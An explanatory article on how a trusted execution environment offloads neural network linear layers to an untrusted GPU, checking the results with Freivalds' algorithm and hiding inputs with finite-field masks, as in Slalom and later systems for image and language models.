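# Checking and hiding the work that an enclave hands to an untrusted GPU during neural network inference

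## Why would an enclave give part of a model to a GPU it does not trust?

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a region of a processor whose memory and code the hardware protects, so that no outside program, not even the operating system, can read or alter them. Enclaves are useful for running a neural network on a computer somebody else controls, as when a hospital sends patient records to a rented server or a company ships its model to customers' phones. Everything outside the enclave is the host, including the operating system, ordinary memory and the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most neural network arithmetic. Most enclaves run on a general-purpose processor (CPU), which is often ten or more times slower than a GPU at this work. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) proposed that the enclave give the heavy multiplications to the GPU beside it, hide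 the data it sends, and check the results. Many later systems have adopted this division of labour.

A remote user cannot see which program an enclave is running, so the hardware provides a signed statement called an attestation. The processor computes a cryptographic hash of the enclave's code, called the measurement, and signs it with a key specific to that hardware. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of how reproducible enclave software is, describes how the user then checks the signature through the manufacturer and compares the measurement with a trusted reference value. A match shows that a particular program is running on genuine hardware. It does not cover anything that happens on an ordinary GPU, and it does not show that the program is free of bugs or where the user's data is going. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026)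 points out that the connection itself has to be tied to the attested environment, or the client may be talking to something else. In Slalom, the user and the enclave set up an encrypted channel as part of attestation, and the user sends the input over it.

### First too little memory, now too little speed

The older enclave designs, Intel SGX and ARM TrustZone, isolate a single process, and their first limit was memory. The SGX processors that Tramèr and Boneh used had 128 MB of protected memory, while VGG16, an image classifier and standard test case in this literature, has about 550 MB of weights. A program that doesn't fit has to move encrypted pages in and out of protected memory, which is very slow. On MobileNet, a smaller classifier, Tramèr and Boneh's enclave processed 16 images a second, while a GPU processed 900.

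Newer designs, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system and applications. SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines on a server) as an adversary and encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never has (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). Protected memory in such machines can reach terabytes, enough for a large language model (LLM). However, users must trust more software, because the protected boundary includes the virtual machine's entire operating system.

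Now that enclaves have plenty of memory, the remaining limit is how fast the CPU does arithmetic. The enclave's protection, including encryption, slows inference only a little. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama2 models ran roughly 4 to 10% slower inside SGX or TDX than on the same CPU without protection, as long as they stayed on one processor socket. The gap between CPU and GPU is much larger. In *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters ran 13 times slower on an unprotected CPU than on a GPU, and 14 times slower in TDX. In *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (Dong and Wang, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model produced 117 tokens (word fragments) a second with a GPU and 6.4 in TDX.

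The gap between GPU and CPU is even wider in rated speed. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists an Nvidia H20 GPU at over 145 trillion operations a second and a modern server CPU at about 1.2 trillion. The GPU's advantage is smaller in text generation, partly because producing one token at a time depends heavily on how fast a chip can read memory, which the GPU does only about eight times faster. Some recent high-end GPUs have hardware protection, but the methods described here assume a GPU without it.

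An enclave can save time by giving a GPU the linear layers of a neural network, which make up most of the computation. A linear layer multiplies its input, a row of numbers x, by a matrix of learned weights W to give xW. Between these layers, non-linear operations change the numbers in some simple way, for instance by replacing every negative one with zero. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications for the product and only a thousand of those simple replacements. For VGG16 on a single CPU thread, Tramèr and Boneh found that non-linear operations took about 1.5% of the computation. If the enclave spent no time on the other 98.5%, it would finish about 67 times sooner. No real system gets that far, since hiding and checking the work take time too, and the non-linear share is larger in language models that read long texts. But the potential saving is large enough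 that the enclave can hide and check the work and still finish sooner.

### Three guarantees that come apart

Giving work to the GPU puts three different things at risk, and a design may protect any of them without the others.

Integrity means that the enclave accepts a wrong GPU result only with a stated small probability. Tramèr and Boneh require the probability that a run ends in a wrong answer to be below a number t, for any input and any behavior by the host. The host can still make the run abort, which the definition does not count as a wrong answer.

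Input privacy means that the host learns nothing about the user's input from what it sees. Formally, for any two inputs, the host cannot use any feasible computation to distinguish a run on one from a run on the other.

Model confidentiality means that the host cannot recover the weights. The formal definition for inputs could also apply here, with two models in place of two inputs, but work on disguised weights usually uses a weaker one. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful when it produces a substitute model that performs about as well as the original, whether or not it recovers every weight.

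One guarantee does not imply another. If a GPU multiplies correctly while its owner copies all the traffic, the computation has perfect integrity but no privacy. If the enclave instead adds a secret random vector r to the input x before sending it, the host sees only noise, but it can still add an error e to the product it returns. When the enclave removes the effect of r, it gets xW + e and cannot detect the error, so the answer is wrong even though the input stayed private. In both cases the host could hold the weights W unencrypted, so neither guarantee keeps them secret.

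Recent work also differs in whether it protects integrity, inputs or weights. Chen and colleagues address only integrity and treat the secrecy of inputs and weights as separate problems. Batan Arachchige and colleagues protect only the input and assume that the GPU computes honestly. Zhou and colleagues protect only the weights. Slalom protects integrity and input privacy but reveals the weights to the host. According to Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Soter, a 2022 system for models on edge devices, multiplies the weights by a secret number and mixes in hidden test inputs, whose answers the enclave already knows, to catch cheating. However, it sends the real inputs to the GPU unmasked.

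### Whose secret, and from whom?

Much confusion in this field comes from running together two settings that use similar machinery.

In the cloud, the adversary is the provider, which runs the server and usually owns the model, and the secret is the user's input. Encrypting the input on its way to the enclave is not enough, because the intermediate results, the values passed between the steps of the network, carry much of the same information. Batan Arachchige and colleagues trained a model to rebuild prompts from the intermediate results that a GPU would see, and it recovered the prompts with almost 80% accuracy when those results were not masked. A cloud system therefore has to hide the values it sends to the GPU at every layer.

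When a company puts its model on a phone or a customer's own server, the adversary is instead the device's owner, and the secret is the model's weights. The owner can dump the device's memory, as *TensorShield* (2025) notes. Zhou and colleagues assume this adversary also has a record of everything that crosses the enclave's boundary, the public model from which the company started, and a little training data (typically under 1% of the original set) collected by querying the model.

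On-device systems often mask intermediate results to protect the model rather than the input, which the user already knows. Someone who sees both the input to a linear layer and its true output has a set of equations in the unknown weights, and enough independent equations determine them. Masks can also protect the secret order used to shuffle a model's weights. TransLinkGuard, one of the systems that Saini and colleagues examine, shuffles the rows and columns of its weight matrices, and the enclave has to shuffle some intermediate results to match. The enclave adds a random mask before shuffling, because an observer could otherwise work out the order by comparing the numbers before and after.

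A proof for one setting therefore does not apply to the other. Slalom's proof of input privacy assumes that the host knows W, so it does not show that the same kind of mask keeps a model secret on somebody's phone. The motives for cheating also differ. A cloud user may worry that someone has tampered with the answer, while a company with models on customers' devices may worry, as Saini and colleagues suggest, that an attacker will alter the computation to bypass a safety filter.

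Work in both settings usually assumes that the enclave itself does not leak. Saini and colleagues call it a secure black box. This is a large assumption, because researchers have published many side-channel attacks on SGX, which infer secrets from by-products such as memory access patterns. Tramèr and Boneh considered most of these attacks a minor concern for neural networks, which perform the same operations whatever the input, but they acknowledged that attacks on speculative execution (work a processor does in advance, on a guess) had damaged SGX more seriously. A leak would threaten privacy, and Chen and colleagues point out that it can also undermine integrity if it exposes the secrets used for verification. Denial of service is normally out of scope because an enclave cannot stop the machine's owner from switching the machine off.

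### Mask, send, restore, check

Saini and colleagues found one pattern, which they call mask-offload-restore, across a range of systems. In Slalom it runs as follows for each linear layer:

1. Before any input arrives, in the offline phase, the enclave draws a random vector r, the mask. It computes the correction term rW and stores it.
2. Once the input has arrived and the layer's own input x is ready, the enclave sends x + r to the GPU.
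3. The GPU returns (x + r)W, which equals xW + rW.
4. The enclave subtracts rW to restore xW. It then tests the result with Freivalds' check, a randomised test that is much cheaper than redoing the product.
5. The enclave applies the non-linear operation itself and starts the next layer with a new mask.

Systems that protect a model on a device change step 3 so that the GPU holds a disguised version of W that is useless without a secret kept in the enclave.

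The arithmetic in step 4 works only because the layer is linear. Suppose the layer instead replaced negative numbers with zero, with x equal to −3 and r equal to 5. The GPU would receive 2 and return 2. The enclave would then subtract the mask's own result, 5, and get −3 instead of the correct answer, 0. The non-linear steps therefore usually stay in the enclave, so the data has to cross the boundary twice for every linear layer. For a single image in VGG16, that comes to more than 50 MB. This much traffic would be impractical over the internet but is tolerable between two chips in the same computer, which allows Slalom to avoid the far slower cryptographic methods designed for distant parties.

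### Whole numbers modulo a prime

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits, which makes the subtraction in step 4 inaccurate. In the common 32-bit format, adding a mask of 10,000,000 to 0.7 gives 10,000,001, and subtracting the mask then leaves 1 instead of 0.7. A smaller mask would preserve more of the input's digits but hide less.

Slalom and many later systems avoid the problem by working in a finite field, the integers modulo a prime p, where numbers wrap around to zero on reaching p. If each entry of r is equally likely to be any number from 0 to p − 1, then so is each entry of x + r, whatever x is. The masked vector on its own therefore reveals nothing about x, and subtracting the correction term restores the product exactly.

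The network's real numbers first have to become integers. Tramèr and Boneh multiply each input and weight by 256 and round. An input of 0.7 becomes 179, and a weight of −0.3 becomes −77, which is p − 77 in the field. Their product is −13,783. Dividing by 256 twice, once for each factor, gives about −0.2103, close to the true product of −0.21. In practice the enclave divides only once and rounds again, so that the next layer's input is still scaled by 256.

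The prime has to be large enough that no genuine result wraps around. Tramèr and Boneh chose 2²⁴ − 3, just within the range where 32-bit floating-point numbers represent every integer exactly. But masked values are spread over that whole range and their products exceed it, so the GPU has to use 64-bit arithmetic for private inference.

Rounding reduced the image classifiers' accuracy only slightly, from 71.0 to 70.6% for VGG16 and from 76.9 to 76.4% for the 50-layer ResNet. The reported effects on language models are larger. Batan Arachchige and colleagues report that TwinShield, a later system for language models, lost up to 1.9% in accuracy. When they applied Slalom's rounding to the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, none of 100 replies matched the original exactly and only 20% of tokens agreed, although the meaning stayed close (93% on a similarity score). Token agreement probably exaggerates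 the harm, since one changed word early in a reply can change everything after it. The test also used an 8-bit setting that Tramèr and Boneh had chosen for image classifiers. Even so, a rounding scheme that is harmless in one kind of network needs to be tested again in another.

Exact arithmetic also makes cheating easier to define. In a finite field, an honest GPU returns the exact product, so any discrepancy means something went wrong. In floating point, two honest machines can disagree in the last few digits, so a check has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest host can try to keep its errors within that tolerance.

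## How can the enclave check a matrix product without redoing it?

Because the arithmetic is exact, the enclave only has to check whether the GPU's answer equals xW, and it can do that without computing xW itself. Rūsiņš Freivalds published the method in 1977. Multiplying two n by n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries of the result is a sum of n products. Freivalds' check takes 3n². For n = 1,000, that is three million multiplications instead of a billion. The check can accept a wrong answer, but the enclave can make the probability of this as small as needed. Chen and colleagues describe it as the usual test in systems that split a network between an enclave and a GPU.

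### Freivalds' lemma

Suppose the enclave has two n × n matrices A and B, and the GPU has returned a matrix C that should equal AB. To check C without computing AB, the enclave draws a random column s of n numbers and computes Bs, then A(Bs), then Cs. Each of these three steps multiplies a matrix by a column, which takes n² multiplications. The enclave accepts C if A(Bs) equals Cs.

A correct C always passes. If the enclave draws each entry of s independently and uniformly from a set S of field elements, then by the lemma a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S.

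The proof is short. Let D = C − AB. Because C is wrong, D has at least one entry that is not zero. Call it d, and say it stands in row i and column j. C passes only if Ds is zero in every row, so row i in particular has to give zero:

d·sⱼ = −(the sum of the other products in row i)

Once the enclave has drawn every entry of s except sⱼ, the right-hand side is fixed. Every nonzero number in a field has an inverse, so exactly one value of sⱼ solves the equation. The enclave draws sⱼ from |S| equally likely values, at most one of which is that solution, so C passes with probability at most 1/|S|.

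The check works modulo a prime because of the step about inverses. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴, which is not prime. An error of 2⁶³ then becomes zero whenever it is multiplied by an even random number, which happens half the time. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, found that their own bound for a related check also fails in 64-bit arithmetic.

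Running the check k times with independent random vectors lowers the soundness error, the greatest probability of accepting a wrong result, to 1/|S|ᵏ. This bound holds however many entries the host alters and however it chooses the changes, provided that it knows nothing about s. Simple spot checks have no such guarantee. If the enclave recomputed 100 random entries of a million-entry product, it would miss a single altered entry 99.99% of the time.

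### A version for one input at a time

During inference, a layer's input is often a single row x rather than a matrix. The GPU returns a row y that should equal xW, and the enclave compares y·s with x·(Ws), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. But computing Ws takes as many multiplications as computing xW. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) therefore point out in *Maverick* that a fresh Freivalds check on one matrix-vector product saves nothing.

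The remedy is to compute Ws in advance, since the weights stay the same from one input to the next. In the offline phase the enclave draws s, computes Ws and keeps both. When y comes back, the enclave accepts it only if

y·s = x·(Ws)

If y is correct, both sides equal xWs. If y is wrong, the error e = y − xW is nonzero, and y passes only if e·s = 0. The argument about sⱼ applies to e as it did to row i, so a wrong y again passes with probability at most 1/|S|. The left side takes |y| multiplications and the right side |x|, where |x| and |y| are the vectors' lengths. Neither side involves W any more. Dumas and Zucca (2017), in *Prover efficient public verification of dense or sparse/structured matrix-vector multiplication*, treat this check as well known. By their count, the tester needs one product with the matrix plus about 4n operations per input for k inputs of length n. From the second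 input on, preparing and checking takes less total work than recomputing the products.

Here is a small example, with all arithmetic modulo 101:

- The weights are W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and the input is x = (5, 6). The correct output is (5·1 + 6·3, 5·2 + 6·4) = (23, 34).
- Offline, the enclave draws s = (7, 9) and computes Ws = (1·7 + 2·9, 3·7 + 4·9) = (25, 57).
- The GPU returns y = (23, 34). The enclave computes y·s = 23·7 + 34·9 = 467, which is 63 modulo 101, and x·(Ws) = 5·25 + 6·57 = 467, also 63. It accepts.
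- If the host changes y to (24, 34), then y·s becomes 474, which is 70. The other side is still 63, so the enclave rejects.

Some wrong answers pass the check. With this s, the answer (24, 22) gives 366, which is 63 modulo 101, so it passes. Exactly 100 of the 10,200 possible wrong answers pass, and a host that doesn't know s cannot tell which ones.

The check saves nothing for matrices this small, because it and the product each take four multiplications. It does save work for larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has layers with 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Computing xW for such a layer takes 14,336 × 4,096, or about 58.7 million, multiplications. The precomputed check takes 14,336 + 4,096 = 18,432, about 3,200 times fewer. The table compares the options, with each check run once.

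| What the enclave does for one input | Multiplications | What it needs in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Computes xW itself | 58,720,256 | W |
| Checks one input with a fresh s | 58,738,688 | W |
| Checks 100 inputs together with a fresh s | about 606,000 per input | W |
| Checks one input with a stored s and Ws | 18,432 | s and Ws |

The check saves less time than the reduction in multiplications would suggest, though. Tramèr and Boneh timed the full check on products of square matrices inside SGX and found it 4 to 8 times faster than computing the product, for sizes up to 2,048. At the largest size, the check needs hundreds of times fewer multiplications. The gap is probably due to memory access. A matrix product uses each number many times after reading it, while the check reads each matrix entry for a single multiplication and spends much of its time waiting for data. On the same processor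 outside the enclave, the check became one to two orders of magnitude faster than the product as the matrices grew.

### How Slalom sets the odds

Slalom brought Freivalds' check to neural networks in enclaves. It works modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3, so a single check with s drawn from the whole field would accept a wrong layer output about once in 17 million times. But Tramèr and Boneh wanted a rate of at most 1 in 2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, which they call 40 bits of soundness.

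Tramèr and Boneh run the check twice on each layer, with independent vectors whose entries are whole numbers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹. That range has slightly more than 2²⁰ members, so two repetitions give the 40 bits. The range is limited because the enclave computes these sums in 64-bit floating point, which represents whole numbers exactly only up to 2⁵³. Each product of a field element (below 2²⁴) and a vector entry (at most 2¹⁹) is below 2⁴³, so the enclave can add about a thousand products before it has to divide by p and keep the remainder. Larger entries would require more frequent divisions. They also tried more repetitions with smaller entries, but the extra sums took more time than the avoided divisions saved.

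For a whole network, the chance that the host gets the enclave to accept a wrong answer is at most the sum of the layers' probabilities. With 50 layers, that is 50/2⁴⁰, or about 1 in 22 billion. This bound is cautious because the run stops at the first rejection, so the host must get the first false layer past its check, and the chance of that is at most 1 in a trillion.

Image classifiers consist mostly of convolutions, which need a slightly different check. A convolution slides a small filter, often 3 by 3, over a grid of positions, and at each position combines all the input channels (layers of the image, such as red, green and blue at the start) into each output channel. Because convolution is linear, a random combination of the output channels equals a single convolution with the same random combination of the filters. The enclave can draw one random number per output channel, compute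 one combined channel, and compare it with the GPU's channels combined using the same numbers. This saves work even on a single image with a fresh s when there are many output channels.

Precomputation again reduces the check to |x| + |y| multiplications. One convolution in VGG16 maps a 28 by 28 grid with 512 channels to another grid of the same size. Computing it takes about 1.85 billion multiplications, while the precomputed check takes about 803,000 per repetition, roughly 2,300 times fewer.

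The enclave can avoid storing secrets by checking a batch of products together. Suppose the GPU has processed 100 inputs with the same W. The enclave multiplies each input by its own random number, adds up the results, and runs the layer once on the sum. It then combines the GPU's 100 outputs using the same random numbers and checks that the two results match. The enclave therefore computes the layer only once per batch, which gives the 606,000 in the table. It can draw the random numbers after the GPU has answered, so nothing has to stay secret from one batch to the next. But the enclave needs W and all the inputs and outputs in memory. Tramèr and Boneh found this prohibitive in SGX, except for small layers, and much more practical on an ordinary CPU. Enclaves that protect a whole virtual machine have enough memory for it.

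### Why the secret vector can serve many times

The proof holds only if the host chooses its error without any information about s. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), a work on tamper-evident hardware benchmarks, gives two conditions for this: the tester draws the vector only after the answer is final, and keeps it hidden from whoever produced the answer. It also describes a corrupted product that passed because the seed for the random vector was public. Slalom's precomputed check does not meet the first condition, because s exists before the input does, so its integrity depends entirely on the enclave keeping s secret. In the small example, anyone who knew that s was (7, 9) could have worked out that (24, 22) would pass.

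The answer also must not change after the check. Xue and colleagues list buffer swapping among the attacks on their kind of system. In this attack, the host lets the trusted module check one set of numbers, then replaces them before the module uses them. Their design, a small protected module beside the GPU's cache, freezes the exact bytes before creating the random challenge and later uses only those bytes. An enclave can get the same protection by copying y into its own memory before checking it.

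Reusing s across layers and inputs saves storage and, above all, avoids computing a new Ws for every input. Tramèr and Boneh justify this by arguing that if the enclave makes n checks with the same secret, the soundness error grows by at most a factor of n. But *SPID-Chain* (2025), which applies similar linear checks to transactions between blockchains, warns that reuse can leak information about the secret if the other party sees which answers pass and adapts its next answer, and it advises using fresh vectors each time. Merbaum and colleagues likewise object that Slalom's stored secret leaks over repeated queries.

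How much the check reveals about s depends on what the host returns. A correct answer passes for every possible s, so its acceptance reveals nothing. When a forgery fails, the host learns only that s is not one of the values for which it would have passed, which in Slalom are at most one in 2⁴⁰ of the possibilities. The chance that at least one forgery passes is still below one in a million after a million attempts, and about one in 1,100 after a billion. A forgery that passes is far more serious, because the host then knows an error e with e·s = 0, and every multiple of e will also pass, on any input to any layer that uses the same s.

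The warnings are right that the bound for a single check does not carry over unchanged to a long series of attempts, but the enclave can limit the series. An honest GPU never fails the check, so the enclave can draw a new s after a single rejection, which takes one ordinary product with each weight matrix. It should also reveal only whether both repetitions passed. If the host could tell from the timing which one had failed, it could attack them separately and would need millions of attempts instead of about a trillion.

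Merbaum and colleagues' protocol needs no stored secret. It is a spot check made reliable by an error-correcting code, a linear rule that lengthens vectors so that any two different vectors end up different in a large share of positions. Anybody can encode the weight matrix in advance and publish the result. When the server returns y, the client encodes y, picks a few positions at random, and uses the published matrix to check a random combination of them. Without the code, the check would usually miss an error in one entry. With a code that spreads every error over at least a fifth of the positions, a check of 100 positions would miss all the altered ones about once in 5 billion times. Errors can also cancel in the random combination, about once in 2 billion times in the 31-bit field they use. The client can repeat the check to lower both probabilities.

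The client draws its random positions after the server has answered, so it has no long-lived secret that could leak. However, this method needs more storage than Slalom's. The encoded matrix is larger than W, while Slalom's enclave keeps only two vectors per layer, or one if all layers share s. Merbaum and colleagues call storage a key bottleneck of their approach. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) describes a different check for enclaves that compute on encrypted data. It represents the expected and returned results as polynomials and tests whether they agree. Unlike Slalom's test, this one still works if the enclave's data leaks.

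Some systems, including Soter and TSQP, use hidden test inputs instead of Freivalds' check. Saini and colleagues explain that this catches cheating only if the host cannot tell the test inputs from real inputs.

### What Slalom gained

Tramèr and Boneh ran their enclave on a single thread of an Intel Core i7-6700 desktop processor and sent the linear layers to an Nvidia Titan Xp. They measured speed in images per second and compared it with a baseline that ran the whole network in the enclave. With the precomputed check, and without hiding the inputs, VGG16 ran up to 20.3 times faster. MobileNet ran 3.6 times faster in its standard form and 6.4 times faster in a modified form. ResNets with 18 to 152 layers ran 6.6 to 14.4 times faster.

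Part of the benefit came from using less memory. Once the enclave has s and the products Ws, it no longer needs the weights, and each Ws is only as long as the layer's input. If every layer shares one s, the storage for VGG16 falls from 550 MB to 36 MB, which fits easily within SGX's protected memory. A check with a fresh s still has to read the weights for every image, and on VGG16 it lost much of its gain to the constant movement of encrypted pages.

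Tramèr and Boneh also measured the check on the same processor outside the enclave, where the memory limit does not apply. It was still faster than direct computation, by up to 19.5 times for VGG16 and up to 8.9 times for MobileNet. This suggests that the factor of 20 is not mainly due to how badly SGX handled a large model in the baseline.

The GPU took at most 10% of Slalom's total running time. The enclave's own work took nearly all the rest, so a faster GPU would have made little difference. The GPU drew 85 watts and the processor 30, but because the GPU was busy so briefly, Tramèr and Boneh estimate that the two together averaged about 35.5 watts. They estimate that Slalom processed about 3.4 to 17.1 times as many images per unit of energy as the enclave alone, with the lower figures including the work of hiding the inputs.

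MobileNet gains least because its design already removes most of the multiplications that Slalom is meant to avoid. It replaces each ordinary convolution with two steps that need fewer multiplications. The depthwise step applies a 3 by 3 filter to each channel separately, so each input value takes part in only nine multiplications. The pointwise step then mixes the channels at each position. Checking the depthwise step takes one multiplication for each input value and one for each output value. Slalom runs the check twice, so it does four multiplications in place of nine. This saves little, especially after counting the time to move data. In VGG16, by contrast, an input value can take part in thousands of multiplications.

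The modified MobileNet drops the non-linear operation between the depthwise and pointwise steps. The two steps then form a single linear operation, which the enclave can check without looking at the values in between. Tramèr and Boneh cite other work showing that this change also improves the network's accuracy.

The same reasoning applies to the ResNets. The 18- and 34-layer versions use 3 by 3 convolutions that mix all the channels, while the deeper ones mostly use pointwise convolutions, which need a ninth as many multiplications for the same number of channels. Checking therefore saves more work on the 3 by 3 convolutions. But depth also helps, because the deeper ResNets add most of their extra layers near the end, where there are the most channels. An operator can estimate the gain for a new network by comparing the number of multiplications in each layer with the number of values that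 enter and leave it.

### What later systems measured

Slalom's figures date from 2018 and the first version of SGX, with its small memory and single-threaded enclave. Later measurements used different workloads and hardware, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show that checking a product still takes much less computation than redoing it.

Chen and colleagues tested checks for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to earlier ones, on an Intel TDX machine with an Nvidia H20 GPU. The checks, which include a floating-point method similar to Freivalds', ran 11.4 to 19.5 times faster than recomputing the same steps in the enclave. For the other linear layers, they consider Slalom's original split of work between the enclave and the GPU effective.

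The check also works without an enclave, if the user's own computer keeps the secret. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems in Buenos Aires and the company LambdaClass developed CommitLLM, a protocol that lets a customer audit a provider's language model after the fact. Checking one token from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a CPU took 1.3 milliseconds in a routine audit, which covers only ten of the model's layers, and about 10 milliseconds in a full audit. Recording the data for a possible audit adds 12 to 14% to the provider's generation time.

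Merbaum and colleagues also run the checker on the user's machine. For a square matrix with 16,384 rows, their client's work, including hiding the input, took 7.27 milliseconds, compared with 135.12 milliseconds for computing the product itself. In a test that checked results without hiding the input, a laptop and a desktop produced text from Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, 81 to 270 times faster with a remote server's help than by themselves. Much of that speedup arose because the model did not fit in either machine's memory, and the laptop alone needed close to an hour for a 128-token reply. With Llama 4, which has 400 billion parameters, the laptop generated 7 to 15 verified tokens a second without a separate GPU, and the desktop generated 24 to 33.

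Training is harder to check than inference because the weights change after every batch of examples, so a stored Ws is soon out of date. Tramèr and Boneh left the problem open and suggested very large batches, each with one check. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) instead lets the GPU keep training while the enclave checks randomly chosen batches in the background, using randomized matrix checks to save time. According to *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023), GINN, a later system by the same authors, trained networks 2 to 20 times faster than an enclave alone. The survey gives an average speedup of 6.5 times for DarKnight, which also protects privacy.

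More recent results for sampled checking look better still. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) examines training with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one training example. At a checking rate of 10%, verification added less than 15% to the training time on every language task, whereas training inside the enclave had an overhead of 8.0 to 9.2 times. However, the guarantee differs in kind from Slalom's, because at that rate a host that tampers with a single step escapes detection nine times out of ten. If it tampers with 50 steps, it escapes about once in 200 times, assuming that each check catches the tampering it covers. Sampling therefore works well only when an attacker has to interfere many times to achieve anything, so GINN also adjusts the training settings to limit what an attacker can do.

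### Which weights did the enclave check against?

Freivalds' check shows that y equals xW for the W from which the enclave computed Ws, but not that W belongs to the model the user asked for. If the host supplied a smaller or altered model at the start, the GPU would multiply by that model's weights and every check would pass. A provider has a motive to substitute a smaller model because it is cheaper to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies this kind of substitution in commercial language model services and considers protected hardware as one remedy, since the user then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer rather than the provider.

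Attestation shows the user which program the enclave runs, but it usually doesn't cover the weights, which arrive afterwards as data. In Slalom's protocol for remote users, the enclave therefore sends the answer together with a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes the model because nobody can feasibly find a second model with the same value. For a public model, a cryptographic hash of the weights is enough. The user compares it with the hash that the model's developer has published, and the attested program guarantees that the enclave computed both the hash and Ws from the same weights.

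A large model is easier to handle in pieces, using a Merkle tree. The provider hashes each block of weights, then hashes the hashes in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. As each block arrives, the enclave can check it against the root, use it to compute the corresponding part of Ws, and then discard it. LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* doesn't use an enclave, but its auditor's key also combines a Merkle root over the weights with secret Freivalds vectors for each type of weight matrix.

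A proprietary model has no public hash to compare. Tramèr and Boneh describe how the provider can instead commit to one model, and each client can then receive evidence that its answers came from the same model as everyone else's. This prevents the provider from quietly giving some clients a worse model, but it doesn't guarantee that the shared model is good.

Slalom's checks use rounded weights, which have a different hash from the file that the developer published. To match these weights to the developer's commitment, either the enclave has to hash the original file and do the rounding itself, or the developer has to publish a second hash for the rounded weights.

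## How can the enclave hide what it sends and receives?

Freivalds' check detects a wrong product but doesn't hide the inputs from the GPU. To hide them, the enclave adds the mask r to each input x before sending it, then subtracts the correction term rW from the result the GPU returns.

Take the same small layer as before, with W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], x = (5, 6) and all arithmetic modulo 101:

- Offline, the enclave draws r = (50, 70) and computes rW = (50·1 + 70·3, 50·2 + 70·4) = (260, 380), which is (58, 77).
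- When the input arrives, the enclave sends x + r = (55, 76).
- The GPU returns (55·1 + 76·3, 55·2 + 76·4) = (283, 414), which is (81, 10).
- The enclave subtracts the correction term and gets (81 − 58, 10 − 77) = (23, −67), which is (23, 34), the correct output.

The enclave can run Freivalds' check on the masked numbers, because (81, 10) should be the product of (55, 76) and W. It can also run the check on the restored numbers. Slalom checks after the subtraction, which also catches a wrong correction term.

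### Why a fresh mask hides the input completely

In the example there are 101² = 10,201 possible masks, and the enclave is equally likely to draw any of them. Every possible input has exactly one mask that turns it into (55, 76). For (5, 6) that mask is (50, 70), and for (0, 0) it is (55, 76). The chance that the GPU sees (55, 76) is therefore 1 in 10,201 whatever the input.

The general proof is the same. For an input of length m and any message v, the probability that x + r = v is the probability that r = v − x, which is 1/pᵐ for every x. Cryptographers call this method a one-time pad, and it hides x even from a host with unlimited computing power. The host learns nothing more from the GPU's reply, because it computes that reply from the message and from weights it already has.

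The argument extends to a whole network if every layer gets its own independent mask. The integrity check does not weaken it, because whether an error passes depends on the error and the check's secret vector s, but not on the input x. The host therefore learns nothing about x from seeing a run abort.

The enclave can use each mask only once. If the enclave masks two inputs with the same r, the host can subtract one message from the other, and r cancels. Suppose the next input in the example were (9, 6) and the enclave sent it as (59, 76). The host would see that the first entry had risen by 4 and that the second had not changed.

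VGG16 needs about 9.1 million random numbers per image. Slalom's enclave generates them with AES, a standard cipher that expands a short secret key into a long stream that nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish from random numbers. The guarantee is therefore computational instead of absolute. Tramèr and Boneh prove it by considering a version of the protocol with truly random masks, in which what the host sees is equally likely for any two inputs. Any feasible way to tell two inputs apart in the real protocol would therefore also distinguish the cipher's output from random numbers. The enclave can also regenerate r from the key whenever it needs it, so it has to store only the correction terms.

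### Noise on ordinary numbers hides less

The proof depends on numbers that wrap around, so it does not cover the simpler approach of leaving the network in floating point and adding noise there. Suppose an input value is a whole number from 0 to 10, and the enclave adds a random whole number from 0 to 100 without wrapping. A sum of 110 means the input was 10, and a sum of 3 means it was at most 3. About one sum in ten narrows down the input, so a vector with 4,096 entries would leak information about roughly 400 of them. If the enclave adds modulo 101 instead, every result from 0 to 100 is equally likely, whatever the input.

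Bell-shaped noise has no sharp cutoff, but it still leaks information because a large sum of value and noise is more likely to have come from a large value. If the enclave processes the same text 10,000 times with new noise each time, the host can also average the messages and reduce the noise to a hundredth of its size. With uniform masks in a finite field, averaging any number of messages reveals nothing. Wider noise leaks less but makes the results less accurate.

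### The correction term costs as much as the layer

Computing the correction term rW means multiplying a row of numbers by the full weight matrix, which is the same work as computing the layer itself. An enclave that did this after the input arrived would do better to compute xW directly, without the GPU. Saini and colleagues found that computing rW at that point, for one weight matrix in each layer of LLaMA-3 8B, took over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than 2 seconds per token across the model's 32 layers. With fresh masks and single-threaded enclave code, the model took 187 seconds to produce the first token for a 128-token prompt.

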